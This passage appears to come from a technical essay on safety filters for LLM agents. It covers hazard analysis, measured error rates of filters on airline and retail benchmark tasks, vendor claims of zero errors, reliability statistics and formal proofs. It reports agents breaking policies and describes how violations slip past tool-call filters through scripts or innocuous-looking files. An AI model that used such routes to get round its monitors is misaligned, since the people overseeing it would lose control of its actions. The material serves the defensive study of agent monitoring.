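Engineers' usual reply to incompleteness is hazard analysis, which starts from the harms that a system could cause and works back to the rules that would prevent them. It can therefore find requirements that no document contains. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson, the co-author of the satellite study, developed. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what. For each action, they then ask how it could cause harm if someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at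 the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon. For the airline's cancellation tool, the answers might include:

- the agent cancels a promotional ticket that the airline doesn't refund;
- the filter blocks a sick customer's valid claim;
- the agent cancels the old ticket before it has secured a seat on the new flight;
- the agent cancels the outbound flight but not the return.

The third answer suggests a rule that is missing from the airline's cancellation conditions: if the customer wants to rebook, the agent must secure the new seat before cancelling the old one. A filter that keeps a record of earlier calls could enforce this. At Warsaw, the same questions would have led to "the spoilers don't deploy although the aircraft is on the runway", and then to how that could happen. In hindsight, it is easy to overestimate the chance that anyone would have thought of a fast landing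 on one leg in a shifting wind.

Hong and colleagues used an automated version of STPA to expand their medical policy. With GPT-5, it generated 5,138 candidate requirements. A person would need about 430 hours to review them at five minutes each, so the researchers sampled 4% at random, had a model merge similar ones, and sampled again. After splitting compound requirements and removing duplicates, they had 38. No medical expert took part. This was reasonable for a research benchmark, but a hospital couldn't claim completeness after discarding 96% of the candidates unread. Some requirements in the resulting policy were also useless because the model had invented them for things the agent's tools couldn't do.

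Expert analysts would produce a shorter and better list, but they couldn't prove it was complete. Their analysis depends on what they can imagine and on how well the diagram matches the real system. It also goes out of date when the agent gets a new tool. Some of the hazards they find will lead to requirements of the four kinds that code can't enforce.

Designers can limit the damage from missing rules by having the filter refuse any call that no rule explicitly allows. If the agent got a new tool, the filter would block calls to it until someone wrote a rule allowing them. This turns many missed violations into false blocks, which are often less harmful and easier to notice because users complain.

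Refusing by default doesn't help when an existing permission is too broad. The airline's rule already blocks any cancellation that doesn't meet one of its exceptions, yet it would allow a customer to cancel the promotional ticket within 24 hours of booking. Refusing by default can also be unsafe, as with the A320's software, which kept the spoilers and reversers locked until specific conditions were met.

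## How often filters are wrong in tests

Premise 4 of the argument for certification is that a properly tested filter makes no errors. Researchers have measured the errors of several filters, all of them research prototypes that had not gone through certification. Some were right every time they blocked a call, but one was wrong almost every time it did. Where the researchers traced the errors, the cause was usually the rules rather than the code that applies them.

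### Three error rates

Precision, the share of blocks that were correct, is only one measure of a filter's errors. Two others are:

$$\text{false-block rate} = \frac{\text{false blocks}}{\text{all permitted calls}}$$
$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{missed violations}}{\text{all forbidden calls}}$$

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 cancellations and the airline's policy forbids 100 of them. The filter blocks 90 of those 100, and also 45 of the 900 permitted ones. Of its 135 blocks, 90 are correct, so its precision is 67%. Its false-block rate is 5% and its miss rate is 10%.

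Miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision can look very different for the same system. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go off course, tested a detector that matches fixed patterns. It missed 14% of the rogue cases and raised an alarm on 78% of the harmless ones. Because only 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, its precision was about 9%. On the same test, a language-model judge had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and a precision of about 60%.

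It also matters whether a study counts calls or whole runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier research in which formal monitors fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. That sounds terrible, but a run can contain dozens of calls. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of permitted calls, with independent errors, the share of 35-call runs it would interrupt at least once is:

$$1 - 0.99^{35} \approx 0.30$$

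### Four filters on fifty airline tasks

The most detailed audit of individual filters comes from Reddy and colleagues. They wrote four filters from the airline's policy:

- The cancellation filter blocks a cancellation unless the policy's conditions are met.
- The baggage filter blocks changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger filter blocks any change to the number of passengers.
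- The read-before-write filter blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

The researchers ran all 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench five times with the filters and five times without, using GPT-4o mini as the agent and GPT-4.1 to play the customer. The benchmark's own evaluator decided whether each run succeeded. It replays the agent's calls in a fresh copy of the database that has no filters, so it would have carried out the blocked calls if the researchers hadn't first removed them from the record.

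They then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs.

| Experiment | Successful runs without filters | Successful runs with filters | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| Replication | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |

The close agreement makes it unlikely that the improvement was a fluke of particular runs. It doesn't show that the filters would help on other tasks, because the replication used the same 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing the unchanged filters on new tasks would be a cleaner experiment.

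### Which blocks were right

To audit the filters, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution for the task. They counted a block as false if the reference solution made the same change, and as correct otherwise. The audit pools blocks from several runs and includes a fifth filter, for basic economy tickets, which they had tried but left out of the main experiment.

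| Filter | Blocks | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| All five | 320 | 257 | 63 | 80% |

The overall precision of 80% doesn't describe any of the filters well. Half the blocks came from the cancellation filter, and without it the precision would be 96 out of 159, or 60%. An airline whose customers mostly wanted to change their baggage would get far more false blocks from the same code.

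The audit's definition of a correct block can also include blocks that misapply the policy. Suppose a customer asks to cancel one booking and the agent proposes to cancel another, which she made an hour ago. The policy permits that cancellation, so a filter that blocks it has misapplied the rule. But the reference solution doesn't change the second booking, so the audit would count the block as correct.

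The definition can also count correct blocks as false. If the agent proposes the right change before reading the record, the read-before-write filter should block it, but the audit would count that block as false because the reference solution makes the same change. Some of that filter's 20 false blocks may be like this. The agent also attempted the same tasks repeatedly, so the 161 cancellation blocks represent far fewer than 161 different situations.

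The audit didn't measure missed violations, because it covered only blocked calls. A filter that caught only one obvious kind of forbidden cancellation could also score 161 out of 161. Crashes wouldn't show up in the audit either, because these filters let a call through when they crashed.

The success rates can't fill this gap, because a run can break the policy and still leave the database as it should be. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study of the same airline tasks, which found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data were hidden violations of this kind.

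### Retail tools that already check

Reddy and colleagues also tried filters on τ²-bench's retail tasks, as a control. The retail tools enforce many of their own conditions. For example, if the agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, so a filter for the same rule can at best duplicate that check.

On eight retail tasks, the number of successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64 when the filters were added. A difference that small could be chance, but a bug explains most of it. When the agent corrected a rejected call and tried again, a wrongly encoded rule blocked the new call too, although the tool would have accepted it. Certification is good at finding this kind of error, and a test of a corrected second attempt would probably have caught it.

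In another control, on a function-calling benchmark, a filter that checked calls against the tools' definitions blocked nothing in 200 test cases. Its precision was therefore undefined (0 divided by 0), though a vendor could truthfully say that such a filter had made no false blocks.

### The agent behind the filters

With the four airline filters in place, the agent still failed 145 of 250 runs (58%). This is the agent's failure rate, not the filters', because after a filter stops a forbidden change, the agent still has to find a permitted way to help the customer. In one task, the filters blocked the agent repeatedly and it never found an acceptable plan, so all five runs failed.

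The filters helped on tasks where they had something to block. On the 26 tasks where at least one filter fired, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In tests with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on the task where the customer gives a false booking time, the agent succeeded in all 16 runs with filters and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The agent also became more consistent, as its chance of succeeding at a task five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%.

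A filter's precision didn't predict how much it helped. When Reddy and colleagues removed the five filters one at a time, only removing the cancellation filter lowered the success rate, by 2 percentage points. Removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. That includes the passenger filter, whose blocks were all correct. They give no margins of error, so some or all of these changes could be noise. The agent may also have often reacted badly to correct refusals.

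GPT-5.2, a better model, started from a higher base, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has replicated this result. Three tasks went worse in runs where the filters had blocked something, and Reddy and colleagues warn that filters chosen for one model may block too much for another. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a filter with two other models on the same airline tasks. Success rose from 39% to 54% for the larger model and didn't change for the smaller one, which rarely broke the policy even without the filter.

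### Counting missed violations

Measuring a filter's misses requires checking the calls it allowed against something other than its own rules. Otherwise the result is zero by construction, like the 0% that Hong and colleagues reported. *NOMOS* applies a second, hand-written set of rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, to recorded runs with and without the compiled filter.

| Domain | Filter | Changes carried out | Violations among them | Share |
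|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

These shares are fractions of all the changes that went ahead, whereas a miss rate is a fraction of all the forbidden changes. The paper also applies the compiled rules to the recordings made without a filter, which allows an estimate of the miss rate. For the airline, the compiled rules would have refused 228 of the 234 changes that the handwritten rules forbid, missing 6, or about 3%. For retail, they would have refused 151 of 188 and missed 37, or about 20%. Precision, the share of refusals that were correct, was high in both cases, at 228 out of 228 for the airline and 153 out of 159 for retail once refused lookups are included.

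Most of the misses came from gaps in the compiled rules. Of the 40 violations that got past the retail filter, 21 broke two clauses for which it had no rule, such as the clause on where a refund may go. Another 14 broke the rule that the customer must confirm a change, mainly because the compiled version of that rule didn't cover changes of address. The last five broke a requirement to look up the order first, which the filter also lacked. In one of the 40 cases, the live filter allowed a call that the compiled rules refuse on replay, so something about the decision wasn't reproducible.

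The handwritten rules also lacked the same two clauses at first, and the measured violation share with the retail filter was only 3.3%. A review of 160 calls, assisted by another language model, exposed the gap. Adding two rules to the checker raised the share to 6.9%, although the filter itself hadn't changed.

Whether an action counts as a violation can also depend on how one reads the policy. The airline's agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the violation rate without a filter drops from 66.3% to 36.8%.

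*AgentTrust* (2026) presents another filter for tool calls. On the paper's own benchmark, the filter's rules missed 5.4% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 2.3% of safe ones. On an independent benchmark, the figures were 6.4% and 2.1%. When a language model also reviewed everything the rules hadn't blocked, misses fell to 0.8% on the first benchmark and 0.3% on the second, but false blocks rose to 9.0% and 4.8%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so a hospital might accept the change for drug doses, but an airline probably wouldn't for cancellations.

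### Effects that a tool-call filter can't see

A coding agent that can run any command can write a forbidden action into a script and then run the script. A filter on tool calls would check only the request to run the file, which looks harmless. *ActPlane* therefore enforces rules in the computer's operating system, which handles every program the agent starts.

Its main test uses 38 rules from 15 software projects, such as "run the tests before committing code". For each rule, a language model wrote two sessions in which an agent complied and three in which it broke the rule. One violation was a direct tool call, one used a script, and one was hidden in a file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed these 190 sessions under five systems and let the agent continue for up to five more steps.

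| System | Violations the agent put right | Violations it didn't | Compliant sessions left alone | Compliant sessions wrongly disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each call | 44 | 70 | 48 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 76 | 48 | 28 |
| Tracking of data between tool calls | 41 | 73 | 52 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 87 | 75 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 28 | 58 | 18 |

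The paper labels the first two columns of counts "true positives" and "false negatives", which makes the table easy to misread. A true positive here means the system detected the violation and the agent then complied. If a filter blocked a forbidden call but the agent still didn't comply, the session counted as a failure. So the 76 failures in the pattern-matching row don't give that filter's miss rate.

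In the paper's separate detection results, the three systems that match patterns in tool calls detected only 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77%. Without its explanations, ActPlane still detected 75%, but the agent corrected the problem after fewer than a third of those detections. The message that comes with a block evidently has a large effect on what the agent does next.

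Pattern matching also wrongly disrupted 28 of the 76 compliant sessions, or 37%. These figures are weak evidence of how such filters perform in ordinary use, because two thirds of the violations were deliberately indirect. The tool-call systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the indirect ones.

ActPlane's own errors came largely from its rules, which a language model had translated from each project's instructions. Overly broad rules caused 17 of its 18 false positives. The model then revised the rules once, using evidence of what had gone wrong in the 28 failed violation sessions, and ActPlane handled 26 of those sessions correctly when retested. Because the retest used the same sessions as the revision, the revised rules would probably do less well on new violations.

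In a second test, on 361 workplace and personal tasks, *ActPlane* prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe. Some of the 28 misses were harmful chat messages, which leave no trace that the operating system could act on.

### Perfect scores and designed tests

*ToolGuardian* covers two decisions: whether an agent may have a tool at all, and whether a particular use of it fits the current task. For the first, Ravindran and Deochake collected eight ordinary tools and eight malicious ones, whose descriptions gave no hint of what they really did. They compared formal logic rules, a conventional program that adds up risk scores, and a language model, all working from the same facts about each tool. With the fullest evidence, including the tools' source code, the results were:

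| Method | Malicious tools rejected | Malicious tools admitted | Ordinary tools rejected | Ordinary tools admitted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 78% |
| Risk scores | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 62% |
| Language model | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 78% |

The two deterministic methods gave different results, and the better one only tied with the language model. There were so few tools that a single different decision would change these percentages noticeably.

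More evidence also didn't always help. Without the source code, the logic rules rejected six malicious tools and no ordinary ones. The source code exposed another malicious tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in legitimate ones, such as a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen. The counts also leave out some inconvenience for users, because they include tools "admitted with restrictions" as admitted. With the fullest evidence, none of the methods admitted any ordinary tool without restrictions.

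On the second decision, all three methods classified 20 out of 20 scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score shows that the implementation matches the specification. They don't present it as evidence of accuracy in use. When they removed the rules about combinations of actions from the risk-score program, it wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. One such combination is a database query followed by an update to an outside project site. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they can leak the data.

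The paper warns that deterministic rules can be wrong and recommends testing them with scenarios written by someone else. A team that tested the weakened program without any multi-step scenarios would have seen a perfect score on the remaining 12.

### Why the results differ so much

Filters work best when they can check a rule against a record, as they can for most of the cancellation rule. But *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline's policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup, so a filter given only a call's arguments couldn't decide them. A filter with a log of the session can check for the lookup, but recognising that a customer has agreed to a change is as hard as recognising a request for compensation.

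Enforcing a filter can do more harm than good when the filter has to interpret language. Besides the airline tasks, Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark in which the agent must recognise from free text when to do something. Their filter used a language model to judge this, and the smaller agent did worse with the filter enforced than with no filter. Showing the agent a record of its tasks worked at least as well as enforcement.

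Other filters make mistakes because they receive incomplete data. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a gate rejected a legitimate change to an order because its verifier received only the first 800 characters of each tool result, and the order's status appeared later in the result. In the airline tests, 27.5% of tool results exceeded 800 characters.

When a filter can't determine what a call will do, its designers have to choose between blocking some harmless calls and allowing some harmful ones. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a filter that stops any call whose effect it can't model, such as a general shell command. In one set of tests, such calls made up 13% of those it stopped, and some may have been harmless. The pattern-matching filter in the ActPlane test allowed any call that matched none of its patterns, which is how most of the indirect violations got through.

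None of this explains the baggage filter's errors. It read the same database as the cancellation filter, and the same people wrote both from the same policy. The right answer depends on the cabin and the customer's membership, which a program can look up. Perhaps the calculation was harder to get right, since the three violations that got past the NOMOS airline filter also concerned baggage charges. Reddy and colleagues checked the baggage filter's 42 blocks and found that 40 were wrong, but nothing about the filter's design would have warned the airline of this.

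## What a claim of zero errors can establish

Most of the filters in these tests made mistakes, but several also had a zero somewhere in their results, and vendors like to quote zeros. Whether a zero supports premise 4 of the argument for certification, that a properly tested filter makes no errors, depends on where it comes from. If testers looked for errors and observed none, the zero only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If they counted in a way that ruled errors out by construction, it gives no information about the error rate. If somebody proved that the filter can't make a certain kind of error, the proof covers every possible input, but it depends on a written specification and on assumptions about the world outside the filter.

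### No errors observed

Suppose a filter decides a share p of calls wrongly, and testers draw n calls at random from the traffic it will face. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so the usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of:

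$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 correct decisions in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the true rate might well be zero.

In Reddy and colleagues' audit, all 161 of the airline cancellation filter's blocks were correct. The limit is 3/161, so up to about 1.9% of its blocks could be wrong in the long run. All 9 of the passenger filter's blocks were correct, so up to 28% could be wrong (from the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for such a small sample). Both limits understate the possible error because the agent attempted the same tasks repeatedly. If the 161 blocks came from only 20 different situations, the cancellation filter's limit would be about 14%. None of these figures covers missed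 violations, which the audit didn't count.

### A million requests without a refusal

AgenticRail sells a gate that makes an agent follow the steps of a workflow in a fixed order. In April 2026, the company used a script to run the same eight-step workflow 125,000 times, which should have produced a million requests. It reported 913,079 decisions and no errors. Taken at face value, this limits the error rate to 3/913,079, or about 3.3 in a million decisions.

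Safety targets for systems in constant use are rates per hour. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), give the conversion. If the software handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is:

$$P(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Ktp}$$

At 1,000 calls an hour, 3.3 errors per million decisions is 0.0033 errors an hour, or about one every 13 days. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Even if only dangerous errors counted, the limit from this test would be more than 300 times too high. Reaching the SIL 1 band would take about 300 million decisions without an error.

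An annex to IEC 61508 lists even longer periods of failure-free operation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its table of how much failure-free history would qualify existing software for each level. For SIL 1 in continuous use, the table lists 3 million hours at 95% confidence, because it uses the stricter end of the SIL 1 failure-rate band. At 1,000 calls an hour, the vendor's test represents 913 hours.

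The same table has a column for functions that a plant rarely needs, where 300,000 failure-free demands are enough for SIL 4, the highest level. The vendor's 913,079 clean decisions don't count toward that total, because a demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. For this gate, that means a forbidden request, and the test didn't contain any. The script sent only valid sequences and the vendor counted a refusal as an error, so a gate that allowed everything would also have had zero errors.

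The figure of 3.3 in a million is therefore a limit on false blocks. For missed violations, n is zero, so the formula gives no limit. The vendor's page nonetheless claims no false negatives, a term that normally means missed violations.

The rest of the planned million requests never reached a decision. The script got no reply to 10,904 of them, nearly all because its rural phone hotspot had dropped out. Each of these failures seems to have ended its workflow, since the number of completed workflows is exactly 125,000 minus 10,904. That would explain why another 76,017 requests were never made.

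Leaving out requests that never reached the gate is reasonable, but seven of the 10,904 were timeouts inside the vendor's own system. In those seven, the gate's record had moved past the step although the client had received no decision. Counting them as errors would raise the 95% upper limit on the error rate from 3.3 to about 14 in a million.

AgenticRail's *Security Hardening* describes smaller tests that did include forbidden requests. The company reports no wrongly allowed request in any of those in the table:

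| Test | Forbidden requests | Highest miss rate consistent with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Million-request test | 0 | No limit |
| Skipped or repeated steps, under heavy load | About 66,700 | 45 in a million |
| Wrong type of action for the step | 3,003 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reused one-time codes | 300 | 1 in 100 |

These limits apply only to the kinds of violation that the company tested. On 3 May 2026, six days after publishing the million-request result, the company found through its daily monitoring that the gate was allowing a type of injected text it was supposed to reject. The pattern for that text had never matched, because its author hadn't accounted for the form in which text reaches the gate. The company fixed this the same day. Before the fix, the gate would have made the same wrong decision on every one of a million requests containing such text.

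In a specification from later that month, AgenticRail (2026) also claims zero missed sequence violations in over a million production decisions, but doesn't explain how anyone looked for them. The company's pressure tests alone total 1,045,508 requests, so it isn't clear how much of that million was customer traffic. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act Compliance Statement* (2026) is more modest. It describes the gate as enforcing "structure, not truth" and says the gate doesn't determine whether an action is correct or lawful.

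### When the limit is too optimistic

The 3/n limit assumes that testers choose calls by statistical testing, in which a random process produces each test case with the probability it would have in actual use (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*). A script that repeats one workflow doesn't meet this assumption.

Deterministic software gives the same answer to the same input, so an airline that sends its cancellation filter the same call a thousand times, with the same record and clock reading, has only one piece of evidence about the rule. Suppose the filter is wrong in 1% of situations. Testing a thousand independent situations would almost certainly expose this, because the chance of seeing no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the tester picks one situation at random and repeats it a thousand times, the chance of seeing no errors is 99%. The repeats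 in the million-request test had some value because the identifiers, timing and load varied. They are evidence that the gate's counters and storage kept working with 50 senders at once, which supports premise 1 more than premise 4.

Real tests usually lie between these extremes. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derived limits that allow for doubts about independence, using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

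A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the software will eventually become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate. One possible explanation is that a very long run without failures can also be a sign that the tests are all alike. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this cautious approach to predictions by calculating the worst-case probability, over a collection of possible starting beliefs, that the software will keep running without failure.

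Attackers don't choose calls at random either. Suppose a filter mishandles a character that occurs in one in ten million ordinary calls. A test of 913,079 random calls would have about a 91% chance of missing the fault, but an attacker who discovers the character can put it in every call.

The filter also affects what the agent proposes next, because the agent reacts to a refusal. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, constructs two systems that behave identically until something is blocked. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. The two look the same in recordings made without the filter, so an airline that tested its filter only on such recordings wouldn't know which kind of agent it had.

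Daniels and Tudor object that the chance of failure may not stay constant. They give the example of a program that counts its own runs and produces a wrong output when the counter overflows. It works correctly 65,535 times and is certain to fail the next time. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Both examples are relevant here because a filter that limits cancellations per hour keeps a count, and the 24-hour rule depends on dates.

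The million-request test took less than four hours, so it was very unlikely to expose faults of this kind. The vendor acknowledges a related gap in that it hasn't tested whether the gate still rejects a one-time code two days later. Daniels and Tudor also note that a clean run is valid only for the version tested, unless someone can justify applying the result to another version. The vendor has since lengthened the timeout and corrected the faulty pattern.

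### Testing for very low failure rates

Even perfect statistical testing becomes impractical when the target failure rate is low enough. Butler and Finelli considered a common aviation target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. At that rate, the expected wait for a failure is over a million years when testing one copy of the software, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

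Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help much, because the ones that cause frequent failures turn up first and each remaining bug takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experimental data on six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about the software should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

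$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. If we apply this roughly to decisions instead of hours, 913,079 clean decisions would justify only even odds that the next 913,079 will also be clean.

Any confidence beyond this has to come from something other than testing. A good development process could provide it, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short track record adds little. If a process has met its reliability target on all n products so far, the probability that it will do so on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from no prior opinion. After ten successes, the eleventh product would still have a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

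Filters can take much less time to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli observe that testing time falls sharply when a system receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in tests. In their example, software that handles one input a month could be shown to meet the aviation target after 16 days of tests. Computing time isn't the obstacle for a simple filter. The compiled NOMOS filter took about 3 microseconds per decision, so it could make the 300 million decisions needed for SIL 1 in about 15 minutes.

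The right answers are hard to establish. A person who spent a minute checking each of those 300 million decisions against the airline's policy would need about 2,500 working years. A second program could check them faster, but its author has to work from the same policy and may make the same mistakes. For example, the NOMOS checker initially lacked the same two clauses as the filter it was checking. The calls would also have to be representative of what the agent will propose, and an airline introducing a new agent has no record of that.

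Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made much the same point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisited their paper after 20 years. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment and the source of the expected answers could be trusted. They thought their basic message still held. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They noted that some nuclear protection systems could in principle be a few lines of code. A filter with one rule could be about as small.

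Daniels and Tudor question the statistical approach. They conclude that many reliability models don't produce results that deserve confidence, and they would rather have evidence, before the software enters service, that it is safe for its intended use. Littlewood and Strigini had already replied to critics of this kind that choosing between development practices is itself a question about probability, because it means asking which practices would lead to fewer accidents. That question seems hard to settle without counting failures. Both sides agree, though, that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the most demanding failure rates.

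### No errors by construction

Hong and colleagues' 0% violation rate was guaranteed, because the same code blocked violations and counted them. The million-request test similarly could not reveal missed violations, because it included no requests that broke the rules.

Checking completed actions against the same rules that a filter applies can only show whether the filter enforced those rules. Any violation means that a call got around the filter or that the live filter behaved differently from the written rules. The NOMOS results contain one such case, a call that the live filter allowed but the compiled rules refuse on replay. The check provides this information only if testers count the violations instead of assuming there are none.

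### No errors by proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For the cancellation filter, an engineer would write the airline's rule as a logical formula and use a program called a solver to look for any input on which the filter and the formula disagree. The solver prints any such input it finds as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the filter follows the formula for every possible input, including combinations that no tester would have thought of.

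Testing all 64 combinations of the rule's six conditions already covers the logic, so a proof is most useful for the time limit. If the programmer had checked for the same calendar day instead of a 24-hour limit, a solver would find a pair of booking and cancellation times for which the filter and the formula give different results. After the correction, a proof would cover every pair of times, which testing could not do.

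The proof shows only that the code matches the formula, so it would still succeed if the airline forgot to mention its promotional fare and the formula left it out. The proof also depends on a model of the environment, which might assume that the database holds the true booking time, that the clock is right, and that the record doesn't change between the check and the cancellation. If the database times out and the filter fails open, the call goes through without a decision from the proven code.

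Littlewood and Strigini raised both difficulties in 1993. They expected better tools to reduce mistakes in proofs. The more fundamental problem, they thought, was that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not the product in the real world. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but at the time they knew of none where this was possible. An airline's cancellation rule seems a plausible candidate today. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

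In aviation, DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets software developers meet some verification objectives by formal analysis, such as proofs, instead of by reviews or tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers also have to state and justify the assumptions behind each analysis. They still have to run some tests on the target computer, because a proof about source code can't show that the compiled program works with the hardware.

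DO-333 also allows a substitute for structural coverage when proofs replace the tests. Among other things, the developers have to show that their set of requirements is complete, meaning it specifies an output for every input condition. This is much weaker than premise 3. The airline's rule is complete in this sense because it gives an answer for every reservation, including one with a promotional fare, but the rule is still wrong.

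Cedar is the policy language behind AWS's controls for agents. Its developers wrote a model of the policy engine in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved, for example, that the model denies any request that no rule permits, and that a matching prohibition always overrides a permission. Customers run a separate program, written for speed. The developers compare it with the model on large numbers of random inputs, so the link between the proofs and the running code still depends on testing. In 2024 they reported that writing the proofs had exposed 4 bugs and random testing another 21.

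These proofs hold for any policy, so they can't show that a particular policy is right. The engine would enforce a mistyped time limit as written. Cedar's analysis tools can help check a policy by comparing two versions of it over every possible request. An airline could use them to prove that a revised policy never allows a cancellation that the old one blocked, but it would still have to decide whether the old one was right.

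### Which policies a filter can enforce

Some policies are impossible for any filter to enforce, however carefully its developers verify it. Ray's main theorem identifies which policies a deterministic filter can enforce when it has to decide on each action before it happens and nobody can undo the action afterwards. To enforce a policy, the filter must never let a violation through and never block or change any action in a compliant sequence. These requirements correspond to zero missed violations and zero false blocks in the previous tests.

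According to the theorem, a filter can do this if and only if two conditions hold:

- Every violation becomes definite at some particular action. Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property.
- The filter's memory is sufficient to recognise whether the actions so far have broken the policy. In Ray's model, the memory consists of a fixed number of states and stored values, plus counters, such as one for each recipient of a payment.

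One direction of the proof is simple. The filter tracks the state after each action, computes the state the proposed action would lead to, and blocks the action if that state is a violation. It never blocks a compliant sequence, because such a sequence never reaches a violating state.

One of the paper's examples, the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, shows the other direction. When the agent proposes the payment, the filter can't determine whether a confirmation will come. If it allows the payment and none comes, the agent has broken the policy and the money is gone. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped a sequence of actions that would have complied. No amount of memory solves this, because the missing information is about the future. The operator would have to change the policy, for example by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

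The paper's running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three policies:

| Policy | What the filter needs | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| P1: Never email personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list | The list, and a correct answer to whether the text contains personal data | Only if that answer is always correct |
| P2: Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day | A running total for each recipient and day, and a trustworthy clock | Yes |
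| P3: Send nothing after the user has withdrawn access | A record that the user has withdrawn access | Yes |

For P2, the filter adds the proposed amount to the recipient's total for the day and blocks the transfer if the sum is over the limit. For P3, it needs to remember one fact. If the code is correct and all payments and messages pass through the filter, it would make no errors on either policy.

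P1 combines an exact check with a question about meaning. A program can look up a recipient in a list, but whether an email contains personal data depends on what the words refer to. "The patient in room 12 has tested positive" may identify someone to a reader who knows the hospital. The theorem assumes that the filter receives a correct answer to every such question. With a language model as the judge, the filter will reliably block every email to an outsider that the judge flags, but it will also reliably send the ones that the judge misses. If the judge missed 2% of such emails, independently each time, and the agent tried to send 50 of them, the chance of at least one leak would be:

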